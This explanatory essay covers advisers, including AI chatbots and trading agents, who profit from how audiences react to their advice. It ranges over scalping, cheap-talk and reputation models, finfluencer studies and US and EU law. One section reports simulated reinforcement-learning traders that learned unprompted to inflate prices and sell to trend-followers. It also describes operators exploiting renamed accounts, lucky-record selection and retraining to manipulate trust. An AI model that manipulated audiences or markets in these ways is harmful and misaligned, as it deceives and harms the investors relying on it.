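# When AI advisers profit from the beliefs their own advice creates

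## How an adviser can gain from being believed

People who give advice often have a personal stake in it. A newspaper columnist may own the shares that the column praises, and a salesperson may earn a commission on whatever the customer picks. Lawyers and economists have studied such advisers for about a century, mostly in stock markets, where a recommendation can change a price within minutes. AI systems now give this kind of advice too. Some trade and also publish opinions about what they trade, and some chatbots earn money for their operators by recommending products. This raises the questions of when such advice counts as manipulation and how an outsider could tell.

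An adviser has a position, meaning they own or have bet on something and will gain or lose money when its price changes. When the adviser publishes a view, readers react, usually by buying or selling, and the price moves. The adviser can therefore profit from what readers believe, even if the belief is false. Publishing a view while holding a position is not suspicious in itself, since investors talk about their investments all the time.

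### Positions, and why words move prices

According to *Stock Purchases and Sales*, a guide on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor site, a long position means owning a security, typically in the hope that its price will rise. A short position is a bet that the price will fall. The short seller borrows a share, sells it at $10, and hopes to buy it back at, say, $8, return it to the lender and keep the $2 difference. If the price rises, the short seller loses money. Closing a position means ending the bet. The owner does this by selling, and the short seller does it by buying back the borrowed share, which traders also call covering.

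A share's price is whatever the latest buyer and seller agreed on. Suppose a popular newsletter praises a small company whose shares trade at $10, and a few thousand readers place orders the next morning. They buy up the shares on offer at $10, then those at $10.20, and so on until enough owners are willing to sell. The price has risen even though the company hasn't changed. Sceptics could push it back down by selling short, but they have to pay to borrow the shares, and they lose money if they give up before the enthusiasm fades.

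*Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2009) measured how share prices moved after recommendations on *Mad Money*, a US television programme presented by the former hedge fund manager Jim Cramer. The programme airs at 6 pm, after the stock exchange closes, so the last price before the show can be compared with the first price the next morning. Across 331 first-time "buy" recommendations in 2005 and 2006, shares opened 3.38% higher on average, after subtracting the move in comparable companies. The jump was 6.69% for companies in the smallest of five size groups and 0.67% for those in the largest.

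Several of the findings suggest that the shares rose because Cramer recommended them, and not because of good news that would have lifted them anyway. Prices in after-hours trading jumped during the hour of the broadcast and did not react while the show was being taped. The jump was bigger when more wealthy households were watching, whereas the number of poorer viewers made no difference, presumably because wealthier people own most of the shares. Shares with no other news around the time of the show gained 3.8% overnight, but after 50 days the gain had shrunk to 1.1%. Engelberg and colleagues also found little evidence that Cramer had any skill at picking shares.

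Most public enthusiasm has a much smaller effect than this. Keasey and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of social media influencers on the financial market performance of firms*, collected about 16 million Instagram posts by influencers with very large followings. The posts generally affected investors' attention to a company and the trading volume of its shares, but not the return on the shares. Only the most extreme posts by the top influencers affected returns, and only briefly.

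An adviser does not need a large following if others pass the message on. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, gives an example in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). In April 2025 an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. It fell back before the White House denied the rumour.

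The message does not have to recommend anything, either. In February 2026 Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has pushed US unemployment to 10.2% and the S&P 500 down by 38%. The essay fuelled a selloff, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, noting among other things that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). But investors sold without being able to check a scenario set in 2028.

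### The arithmetic of selling early

A simple formula shows when an adviser needs the advice to be true. Suppose the adviser buys N shares at a price p0 and then recommends them. The recommendation moves the price to p1. The adviser sells a fraction a of the shares at that price and keeps the rest until the excitement is over, when the price settles at its lasting value, v. Then:

profit = N[a(p1 − p0) + (1 − a)(v − p0)]

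The first term is the profit on the shares sold into the audience's reaction, and the second is the profit on the shares held until the truth comes out.

Suppose an adviser buys 1,000 shares at $10 each. The advice lifts the price to $12, but each share is really worth $9. If the adviser sells everything at once (a = 1), the profit is 1,000 × $2 = $2,000. If the adviser holds everything (a = 0), the loss is 1,000 × $1 = $1,000. A reader who bought at $12 because of the advice loses $3 a share either way.

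Now suppose the advice was good and the company is really worth $15. The table compares the adviser's profit in the two cases.

| Fraction sold at once (a) | Bad advice (v = $9) | Good advice (v = $15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $3,500 |
| 0 | −$1,000 | $5,000 |

Whether the advice was good or bad makes no difference to the adviser's profit in the top row and a $6,000 difference in the bottom row. A one-dollar change in the lasting value changes the adviser's profit by N(1 − a), which is $1,000 for an adviser who holds all the shares, $500 for one who sells half, and nothing for one who sells them all. In the bad-advice case, the adviser breaks even by selling a third of the shares at the inflated price. A reader who bought at $12 gains or loses the full dollar on each share, however much the adviser sells.

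The *Mad Money* figures follow the same pattern. Someone who already owned one of the shares that had no other news would have been 3.8% ahead of comparable shares if they sold the next morning, and 1.1% ahead if they held for 50 days. A viewer who bought that morning would have been about 2.6% behind by the end of the 50 days.

For a short position the signs flip, and the profit is N[a(p0 − p1) + (1 − a)(p0 − v)]. Some short sellers are open about how high their a is likely to be. Muddy Waters, a firm that publishes critical reports on companies whose shares it has sold short, tells readers that it aims to begin covering most of its position as soon as a report is out. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that the firm later added "possibly all" to this warning. A high a means the adviser had little to lose by being wrong,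 but it doesn't prove that the adviser disbelieved the advice, because there are ordinary reasons to leave early, such as limiting risk.

To sell into the reaction, the adviser must also buy before the audience does. There is decent evidence that followers do trade second. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi used records from a Nordic platform where investors can see and follow each other's trades. The platform automatically signed new users up to follow certain influencers, in a way that was close to random, so Hull and Qi could separate influence from people's tendency to follow those who already think like them. Following someone raised the overlap in what the two people sold by 4.6 percentage points, nearly tripling the average, but raised the overlap in what they bought by only 0.3 points. Followers traded a day after the influencer on average, which would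 give an influencer plenty of time to exploit them.

The formula ignores trading costs and assumes that the adviser can sell at p1 without pushing the price back down, which is unrealistic if N is large. It also assumes that the advice cannot change v, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a widely believed rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that make it fail.

### Being right, being believed and being paid

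The two terms of the formula correspond to two sources of gain, and there is a third outside it.

- **Gain from being right** is profit that arrives only if the advice turns out true, whoever heard it. A trading program that keeps its analysis private and holds what it buys has only this kind of gain, and so does a forecasting system scored on accuracy, provided its forecasts cannot influence the events.
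- **Gain from being believed** is profit that comes from how the audience reacts, whether or not the advice is true. A trading agent that posts about its own holdings can gain this way, as can an AI agent tied to a crypto token whose price responds to what the agent posts.
- **Being paid to speak** brings a fee or commission from somebody who wants the recommendation made. A chatbot whose operator earns money when it recommends a product belongs here.

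An AI system can "gain" without wanting anything, because "gain" can mean money that goes to its owner or operator, or a score that its training pushes it to raise.

In practice, the sources of gain mix. A commission that the seller pays only when a customer buys depends on the customer believing the advice. Hull and Qi looked separately at influencers who had disclosed a relationship with the company running the platform. These influencers held and traded more of the affiliated brokerage's own products and traded in a style that brought in more fees, but their risk-adjusted returns were no better. Followers who copied them would have adopted a trading pattern that suited the brokerage, even if every trade was honestly reported.

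### What changes when the adviser is an AI system

Human columnists with a financial stake in what they write about are a familiar problem. AI makes the problem bigger, mainly because one system can reach many people, trade quickly, and may learn to exploit its audience without anyone planning it.

The AI advisers that most people meet are chatbots built on language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. By mid-2025, ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users. Investors who would once have read different newspapers can now put their questions to the same system. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), Xiaoxue He tested whether this makes them trade alike by comparing 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five trading days before each. During the outages, private investors made 6.3% fewer trades, and measures of disagreement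 about individual shares rose. Share prices also moved less in step. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of price movements during the outages, compared with 17.0% when ChatGPT was working.

An earlier study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue, which Chong describes in *Generative AI and the stock market*, found that trading volume fell by roughly 10% across eight ChatGPT outages in 2023. The marked decline came only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. In this study, the drop was larger among professional investors than among private ones.

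Neither study had records of what people asked ChatGPT or what it answered, so their results support only limited conclusions. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) had such records for a chatbot, and found in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the tone of its answers about shares was correlated with unusual returns on the same day. But Professor Wu, a co-author, told CUHK Business School that the chatbot mostly reflects existing market sentiment, though users who trust its answers could push a price up by acting together. So there is reasonable evidence that a shared chatbot makes investors behave more alike, and much weaker evidence that a chatbot's answers have moved prices independently of that sentiment. The first finding alone matters to an adviser with a position, because an audience that acts in unison produces a larger gap between p0 and p1.

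Speed matters because the inflated price may not last. A person who publishes a report still has to place the orders to close the position, but a program could post and sell within seconds and repeat this across many small positions. This is mostly a possibility for now, as AFM reported in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that humans usually still set the limits and approvals.

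The remaining concern involves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to do what raises a numerical reward. In the version Goldstein describes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a trading program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. It tries an action and updates the table based on how much money results. At first it experiments a lot, and over time it settles on whatever has paid best.

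Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji put several more advanced programs of this kind, which can also plan ahead, into a simulated market with traders who buy whatever has been going up. When an asset's true value rose, the programs bought until the price was well above that value, then sold as the price came back down, at the expense of the traders who had followed it. Nobody had told the programs to do this, and they could not communicate with each other.

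Goldstein thinks such experiments are quite informative about real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, behaves the same way in a laboratory as outside it. That seems right about the programs but less clearly right about everyone else in the simulation. The strategy's profit in a real market would depend on how many people there chase rising prices, a number the experimenters had to assume. The programs also influenced others only by trading, whereas a language model with a position in the market could influence them by writing as well.

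The experiment does show that a system can arrive at this strategy simply by being rewarded for profit. A dollar from the first term of the formula raises the reward as much as a dollar from the second. If a system's posts can shift p1, and doing so is easier than working out v, then training on profit will tend to favour posts that move the audience over accurate posts.

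## Does a stake in the outcome make advice more or less trustworthy?

Some people trust an adviser more for having a financial stake in the advice, others trust the adviser less, and both have reasonable arguments. Much of the disagreement depends on how long the adviser keeps the position after giving the advice.

### Two arguments about the same position

The case for a stake goes by the name "skin in the game". Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose actions might harm other people should have to bear some of the damage. They consider this necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. For investment advice, the argument runs roughly as follows:

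1. An adviser who owns what they recommend loses money if they are wrong.
2. People rarely bet their own money on something they think is false, so the position is a sign of sincerity.
3. Advisers who are often wrong lose their money and drop out, which leaves the better ones.
4. Research is expensive, and the profit from a position pays for research that nobody would otherwise do.

Activist short sellers, who publish criticism of companies they have bet against, rely heavily on the premise that a financial stake pays for research. Companies employ people to publicise their good news, but hardly anyone can earn a living by looking for false financial accounts unless they can bet on what they find.

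The case against a stake starts from the same position:

1. An adviser with a position gains when the audience reacts, and gains more when it reacts strongly.
2. The adviser decides which facts to look for, which to leave out and how confident to sound.
3. The audience can't check most of these choices before it has to act.

Advisers who hold a financial position will tend to give advice that favours it. This can happen even to sincere advisers, because people easily believe things that make them money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission holds a mild version of this view. Campbell, DeAngelis and Moon (2019), in *Skin in the game*, quote its warning that stock positions "can create pressure" on an analyst's independence, though they need not cause bias.

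The premises about losses, sincerity and dropping out all assume that the adviser still holds the position when the truth emerges. Someone who sells the next morning loses nothing if the advice later proves wrong. In the profit formula, only the fraction kept, 1 − a, gives the adviser a stake in whether the advice is right. Readers who learn that an author owns the shares today still don't know whether the author will own them next week.

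The premise about research is different, because a quick exit can fund research as well as a slow one. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) examines 124 short-selling campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011. The campaigners were small investors who faced limits on short selling and the risk that prices would rise while they waited, so they published what they knew to persuade shareholders to sell. Shareholders sold, and the companies lost $14.8 billion in market value, or about $120 million per campaign. Views of the companies' official filings also spiked, which suggests that many readers checked the claims.

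This is decent evidence that small investors can make money by uncovering bad news. It is weaker evidence that the news was accurate, since owners would also have sold if they had believed a false report. An early exit rewards good research only if the audience can tell good research from bad.

### Why advice gets vaguer as interests diverge

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and that the listener can't verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). In that model, an adviser knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener takes an action that affects them both. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple case.

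Let the quality of an investment be θ, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to invest θ. The adviser wants the listener to invest θ + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual investment and the one they want.

The adviser cannot give precise advice that the listener will believe. If b is 0.1 and the listener takes every number at face value, an adviser who sees 0.4 will report 0.5. The listener can work this out and so stops taking the numbers at face value.

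Vague advice can still be honest, however. Suppose the adviser says only "weak" or "strong", with the line between them at x. A listener who hears "weak" invests the average of that range, x/2, and one who hears "strong" invests (1 + x)/2. For the line to hold, an adviser who sees exactly x must not care which word they use. Their preferred investment, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

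x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the line between "weak" and "strong" is at 0.3. "Weak" means anything from 0 to 0.3 and leads to an investment of 0.15, while "strong" means anything from 0.3 to 1 and leads to 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.2 wants an investment of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they have no reason to lie.

By the same reasoning, when there are more than two categories, each is 4b wider than the one below it. A bigger conflict therefore leaves room for fewer categories. Seven fit when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, the adviser can't convey anything.

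The lower categories are also narrower, so an adviser who wants people to buy is more informative when the news is bad. Readers of investment articles seem to respond accordingly. Campbell and colleagues studied 104,952 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analysis and must disclose their positions. Share prices responded more to an article's tone when the author had a position, but only when the tone went against that position, as when a shareholder criticised the company.

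An adviser who plans to sell at once has a much worse conflict of interest than one with a small bias b. They want the price as high as possible whatever the share is worth, so they would always pick the most bullish message, and a listener who knew this would ignore it. Even this adviser may be credible about comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to sell one of them, no matter which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

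### How a reputation can survive a lie

The model above covers a single conversation. An adviser who wants an audience next month has a reason to be honest today, but that reason is often not enough. Benabou and Laroque (1992) showed why in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. Honest advisers are sometimes wrong, so a lie can pass for an honest mistake.

In their model, an asset is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. The adviser sees a clue that is right with probability p. An honest adviser reports the clue, while an opportunist sometimes reports its opposite. The audience never sees the clue and learns only whether the report turned out right.

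Suppose p is 70% and the audience thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is honest. Suppose also that opportunists reverse the clue half the time, so they are right half the time, and that the audience knows this. A report then has a 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 chance of being right, so a report of good news raises the price from 50 cents to 66.

Now an opportunist sees a bad clue, announces good news and sells at 66 cents. The asset pays nothing. By Bayes' rule, the audience's new estimate that the adviser is honest is:

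(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.34 ≈ 71%

The adviser's next announcement of good news will still lift the price to 64 cents. After two correct calls, trust is back up to 82%, higher than before the lie. There was also a 30% chance that the clue was wrong and the lie came true, which would have improved the adviser's reputation.

The damage depends on how often honest advisers are right. The table keeps everything else the same.

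| How often honest advisers are right | Price after "good news" | Trust after one wrong call | Price after the next "good news" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54 cents | 78% | 54 cents |
| 70% | 66 cents | 71% | 64 cents |
| 95% | 86 cents | 29% | 63 cents |
| 100% | 90 cents | 0% | 50 cents |

Concern for reputation does a lot to keep advisers honest in fields where honest experts are nearly always right, but it works only weakly in fields like picking stocks, where even honest experts are often wrong.

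Pseudonyms weaken the check further. Mitts (2020) points out in *Short and Distort* that an author can abandon one pseudonym and start again under another. In the table's bottom row, the audience's trust in a liar would then return from zero to 80%. The audience could refuse to believe any new name, but that would also shut out honest authors who use pseudonyms because of an employer's rules or the fear of a lawsuit. And under Bayes' rule, an audience that starts with no trust in an author can never learn to trust that author.

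### What happened to prices afterwards

Mitts looked for this behaviour in 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies worth at least $2 billion, published on Seeking Alpha from 2010 to 2017. The comparison group was attacks published under real names on companies of similar size, industry and volatility. Share prices fell by about 1% around publication in both groups, but after the pseudonymous attacks they recovered about 31% of the fall within five trading days. Mitts put the total mispricing at $20.1 billion.

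Options trading followed a similar pattern. Around publication, demand rose for put options, which pay off when a price falls, and then shifted to call options, which pay off when it rises. The price reversals came when the author had a good record or no record. Pseudonymous authors were especially likely to stop publishing once the market stopped reacting to them. This is what the reputation model predicts, though Mitts could not see who was trading.

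Carson Block of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters disputes nearly all of this. In *Distorting the Shorts*, Block (2022) split the articles in Mitts's data into groups. Only 359, or 20.9%, disclosed a short position, and prices did not rebound after those. The rebound came mainly from another 402 articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices often swing anyway. The remaining 959 hardly moved prices. Mitts answered, in the *New York Times* as quoted by Block, that some authors could be lying about their positions.

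Block and Mitts both have a stake in the argument. Block's firm makes money from short reports, and Block complains that Mitts earns consulting fees from companies that short sellers have targeted. The Japan Times (2022) reports that Mitts contacted one such company, Farmland Partners, within weeks of first publishing the analysis. Mitts told the newspaper that "it's important to have bears".

Block's point about earnings is serious, because Mitts did not match the articles by how close they were to an earnings announcement. But it explains the difference between the two groups only if earnings affected the pseudonymous articles more than the signed ones. The missing disclosures are less reassuring than Block suggests, since an author trying to mislead readers would have reason to hide the position.

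David Quinton Matthews attacked Farmland Partners under the name Rota Fortunae. According to Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller*, he later settled a defamation suit by admitting to false statements and to profiting from short-dated put options.

Authors who disclose their positions seem more trustworthy. Controlling for the article's content and other news, Campbell and colleagues found that share prices rose 0.4% over two days when an author disclosed a long position and fell 1.2% when an author disclosed a short one. These moves did not reverse, and prices kept drifting down for 60 days after short disclosures. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people tend to trust analysts with positions less, but some of those experiments had only one round, so the analysts had no reputation to protect. Together with Block's breakdown, this evidence suggests that undisclosed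 positions are a bigger worry than disclosed ones, although nobody audits what Seeking Alpha's authors disclose.

Seeking Alpha has editors, and reputation seems to work much less well on sites without them. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They used a statistical model to separate skill from luck:

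- 28% of the posters were skilled, and following their advice earned up to 2.6% a month more than expected for the risk.
- 17% were unskilled, and their advice made no difference.
- 55% were "antiskilled", and following their advice lost 2.3% a month.

The skilled posters had fewer followers than the others and posted less often. They tended to go against recent price moves, while the antiskilled posters chased them. Followers could have used these signs to find the better advisers, but mostly didn't. This weakens the hope that bad advisers will drop out, because an adviser can lose followers' money for years and still have an audience. These findings don't show that the antiskilled posters were dishonest, since someone who sincerely chased rising prices would also count as antiskilled.

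The pattern in crypto is closer to what you would expect if advisers sell early. The Kelley School of Business describes a study by Merkley, Piorkowski, Williams and Pacelli of about 36,000 tweets from 180 prominent crypto influencers over the two years to December 2022. The coins they mentioned rose 1.83% on average in the first day. Later returns averaged −1.02% by day five and −6.53% by day 30, and were worse when the influencer claimed to be an expert.

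The researchers consider this consistent with influencers pumping up coins to sell them, but it also fits influencers who simply want attention. Steady prices would not have ruled out a financial motive either. *How crypto influencers manipulate vulnerable investors* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2024) summarises a reply to the study by Alan Jagolinzer, who notes that some influencers profit by selling conference tickets or merchandise to people who hold on to their coins. These influencers' hype might keep prices stable or rising for a long time.

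### Whether an AI adviser has a reputation to lose

These studies concern human advisers, or at least accounts that people took to be human. The operator of an AI system, however, can rename, copy or retrain it, and each of these affects reputation differently.

Renaming is the easiest case because it has the same effect as taking a new pseudonym. AI also makes it easier to run many names at once. Suppose an operator opens 1,000 accounts that make random calls on whether shares will rise or fall. After five calls, about 31 accounts will have perfect records by luck, and the operator can delete the rest. Assuming the 70% accuracy from the example above, an audience that began by giving each account a 50% chance of being honest would give each of those 31 an 84% chance. People could always do this by hand, but writing 5,000 plausible analyses took a lot of work before AI.

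Copying could make reputation work better. If thousands of copies give advice under one name, outsiders have far more calls to judge, and bad luck is no longer a believable excuse. Over 100 independent calls, an honest adviser in the example would get about 70 right and an opportunist about 50. But the calls have to be independent, and a hundred copies praising the same share count as one call. A system that misled people only about things its operator owned could also hide a few lies among thousands of honest answers. Someone would have to know the operator's positions to tell the lies from the honest answers.

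Retraining changes an AI adviser without changing its name, so users who have had a year of good answers will probably trust next month's version, even though an earlier version gave those answers. An operator could build trust with an honest version and then exploit it with a different one.

The risk of losing trust can discourage bad advice only if someone would suffer from the loss. A company with a famous chatbot has a lot to lose, so concern for its reputation probably restrains it, at least where users can recognise bad advice. The owner of an anonymous trading agent has almost no reputation to protect. The agent itself will learn to protect its reputation only if its training reward includes the later profits that a lie would put at risk. Even bankruptcy may not remove a bad agent, because the owner can give a copy of the program a new name and more money.

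## Scalping: trading on the effect of one's own recommendation

Concern for reputation often fails to stop advisers from selling into the reaction they cause, so courts and lawmakers have had to decide what, if anything, is wrong with this practice, known as scalping. A scalper takes a position, recommends it to others, and then closes it on the price move that the recommendation caused, without telling them. In the profit formula, a scalper's a is close to 1.

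An adviser can engage in scalping without lying. The company may be good, the figures may be correct, and the adviser may believe every word of the recommendation. American and European law both prohibit it, though for different reasons.

### The Capital Gains newsletter

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Harry Schwarzmann's firm, Capital Gains Research Bureau, was a registered investment adviser. It mailed a monthly newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. The firm described the newsletter as "devoted exclusively" to protecting and increasing their capital.

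On six occasions in 1960, the firm bought shares in a company shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment. Each time, the price and the volume of trading rose within a few days, and the firm sold at a profit. It also once sold a company's shares short, told readers that they were overpriced, and covered ten days later. Subscribers heard nothing about any of these trades. The U.S. Supreme Court printed a summary of them by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

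| Company | Firm bought | Newsletter recommended | Firm sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Insurance | 15 March | 18 March | 29 March | $1,125 |
| United Fruit | 13–20 May | 27 May | 6–10 June | $10,725 |
| Creole Petroleum | 5 and 14 July | 15 July | 20–22 July | $1,763 |
| Hart, Schaffner & Marx | 8 August | 12 August | 18 and 22 August | $837 |
| Frank G. Shattuck (partly through options) | 11 October | 14 October | 25 October | $695 |
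| Union Pacific | 28 and 31 October | 1 November | 7 November | $1,757 |
| Chock Full O'Nuts (short) | sold short 14 October | criticised 14 October | covered 24 October | $2,772 |

The profits add up to about $19,700, although the firm disputed some of the figures. More than half came from United Fruit, where the firm made 9% on its money in under a month.

The SEC asked for an injunction, a court order that would require the firm to tell readers if it had traded a share just before recommending it or intended to sell it soon afterwards. The SEC did not ask for a fine or compensation.

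### An older picture of dishonesty

A trial judge refused the injunction because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that any client had lost money. The federal appeals court in New York agreed by five votes to four. In the Second Circuit's ruling in the same case (1962), Judge Leonard Moore listed what was missing from the SEC's evidence:

- false statements or figures in the newsletter
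- unsound advice
- a bribe or fee for praising a share against the firm's own beliefs
- a scheme to get rid of worthless stock
- a purpose of pushing the price up artificially in order to sell at a profit.

This is roughly how most people would picture a dishonest adviser. Either some of the advice is false or worthless, or the adviser has a corrupt reason for giving it. Moore found neither and concluded that Schwarzmann had at most profited from "the predictable market effect of his honest advice".

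Moore had also doubted that the recommendations moved prices much. In the Second Circuit's first ruling on the case (1961), he argued that 5,000 newsletter readers could hardly move the price of Union Pacific, which had 22 million shares outstanding. But the firm often mailed the newsletter to about 100,000 non-subscribers as well, and average daily trading in United Fruit more than doubled after the report, from 5,955 shares to 13,150. If each price had been equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would have moved in the firm's favor only once in 128 tries. That calculation makes the SEC's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the SEC may have picked out the trades that fitted.

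A better objection was that the firm had nothing useful to disclose. Thousands of people owned these shares, so readers would have learned little from knowing that the firm did too. A promise to sell within two weeks might have turned out false, since the firm's plans depended on the market. Still, the firm had closed all seven positions within two weeks, and it could at least have told readers that this was its habit.

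Judge Charles Clark, dissenting in 1962, thought the majority had misjudged where fraud was likely to occur. An adviser normally sells clients only advice, so he has little chance to cheat them directly. The danger arises when clients act on the advice. Clark added that the SEC would almost never be able to prove that an adviser disbelieved a recommendation, because a plausible case can be made for a great many shares.

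The case nearly ended there, because Archibald Cox, who as Solicitor General decided which cases the government took to the Supreme Court, advised the SEC to write a specific rule against scalping rather than appeal. Cox (1962) offered to file the appeal "against my better judgment" if the SEC insisted. In a draft reply, the SEC's chairman, William Cary (1962), described an adviser who claimed to do financial research but had no research department and passed on unchecked rumours. Cary wrote that the SEC could do nothing about this adviser under the appeals court's ruling, because it couldn't prove that the adviser doubted the rumours.

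### Why sincere belief is no defence

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in December 1963, with one justice dissenting. Justice Arthur Goldberg's opinion began with the history of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the last of six laws that Congress passed to curb abuses in the securities industry after the crash of 1929. The SEC had studied the advice business in the 1930s, and advisers had told it that a financial interest could bias advice without the adviser noticing. One leading adviser said the emphasis should be on subconscious motives. The head of the main professional association told Congress that its founders had meant to avoid selling securities and to earn their income from fees that clients knew in advance.

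The Act banned any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Goldberg concluded that Congress had wanted to remove conflicts of interest, or at least expose them, whether or not the adviser knew they were influencing him. Requiring the SEC to prove an intention to harm would defeat that purpose.

The firm replied that fraud had always required intent and injury. Goldberg answered that this was true mainly of lawsuits for damages between parties who owed each other no special loyalty. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, legally required to put clients' interests first, and courts had long expected fiduciaries to reveal every important fact. Courts had also demanded less proof when the plaintiff sought an order about future conduct, and the SEC wanted only an order requiring the firm to make a disclosure to its clients.

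Goldberg then explained why the trades were an important fact. An adviser who secretly trades on the effect of a recommendation might choose a share because it will do well in the long run, which benefits the client, or because readers will rush to buy it, which benefits the adviser. In the formula, the first reason corresponds to a high v and the second to a high p1. The adviser may have both motives and not know which one decided the choice. Courts should not have to "separate the mental urges", so clients must get the information they need to judge whether the adviser is serving "two masters" or one.

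This defeated the argument that the advice was honest. The fraud consisted of engaging in a practice with so much potential for abuse without disclosing it. Goldberg did not find that Schwarzmann disbelieved his own advice.

Advice could be fraudulent even if it was sincere, because subscribers were paying for a disinterested opinion and the firm had told them they were getting one. They could have been deceived about that even if every recommendation was sound.

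Goldberg drew on an older case, *Ridgely v. Keene* (1909), from the New York Appellate Division. Ridgely wrote a daily market letter for about a thousand clients, and in 1902 he secretly agreed to promote Southern Pacific shares for a group of stockbrokers. He was a paid promoter rather than a scalper. He later sued the brokers for his pay, boasting that he had persuaded his readers and others to buy more than 100,000 shares, and a jury awarded him $3,000. The appeals court threw out the award because the agreement was a fraud on his readers. Ridgely said he had honestly expected them to profit, but the court called this belief "wholly immaterial".

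An adviser can sincerely believe a recommendation on the day it is made and still have a reason to keep quiet when that belief weakens. Ridgely admitted in his testimony that he kept telling clients to hold the shares after he began to doubt them, because he wanted to keep faith with the brokers.

Justice John Harlan, the dissenter in *Capital Gains*, thought the evidence showed only that the firm had profited from the foreseeable reaction to "sound and impartial investment advice". He noted that its trading profits were under $20,000, while its publishing business took in about $570,000 a year. He therefore saw no basis for inferring that self-interest had tainted the advice.

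That comparison makes the conflict look smaller than it was. The $570,000 was income before expenses and included other publications. At $18 each, 5,000 subscriptions to this newsletter brought in about $90,000 a year, and the trades earned more than a fifth of that in eight months. That seems enough to influence which company the firm wrote about next.

Harlan's argument from the text of the law was stronger. The Securities Act of 1933 expressly banned misleading omissions in the sale of securities, but the 1940 Act contained no such clause. Goldberg supposed that Congress had thought it unnecessary by then because courts were already treating silence as a form of fraud. Harlan replied that Goldberg had cited only one federal case from before 1940, and that it involved advisers who had in effect taken bribes. David Ferber (1962), an SEC lawyer, had searched for the reason at the appeals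 judges' request and reported finding nothing in the records to explain the difference.

### What the ruling did not do

The decision allowed courts to order disclosure but, despite its language about the morals of business, did not ban advisers from trading in the shares they recommend. Some advisers had told the SEC in the 1930s that all such trading should stop, but Goldberg said that the Court "need not go that far". The firm could still buy shares, recommend them and sell them within a fortnight, as long as it told its readers.

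The order didn't require the adviser to reveal everything it owned, either, only its dealings in recommended shares just before and after recommending them. The Court did not find that the advice was bad or that anyone had lost money by following it. It also noted that other considerations might matter in a criminal case.

The reasoning depended on the adviser's duty of loyalty to clients, so it does not automatically apply to a commentator who owes readers no such duty.

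### Europe treats scalping as market manipulation

European law doesn't need a duty of loyalty. Article 12(2)(d) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, counts someone as manipulating the market if they:

- have already taken a position in a financial instrument, such as a share
- use the media, including the internet, to voice an opinion about it or its issuer
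- go on to profit from the opinion's effect on the price
- fail to disclose the conflict of interest to the public at the same time, "in a proper and effective way".

Article 15, in the consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, bans market manipulation and attempts at it.

Nothing on this list requires the opinion to be false or insincere. A separate provision on spreading misleading information applies only to people who knew or ought to have known it was misleading, but the scalping provision has no such condition. It also protects more people than *Capital Gains* did. The wrong in that case was done to subscribers who had paid for loyalty, whereas market manipulation wrongs anyone who trades at the distorted price, including people who never read the recommendation.

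Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2003) had already classed scalping as manipulation, in a decision that cited *Capital Gains*. The main defendant was an editor at an investment magazine who also advised several funds, one of which managed up to €472 million. The funds usually followed his recommendations without question. Nine times in two weeks in October 2000, he bought shares, recommended them to the funds, and sold as soon as the funds' orders had pushed up the price. He made about €115,000, partly with money an accomplice had raised by telling investors that the editor could "push" prices.

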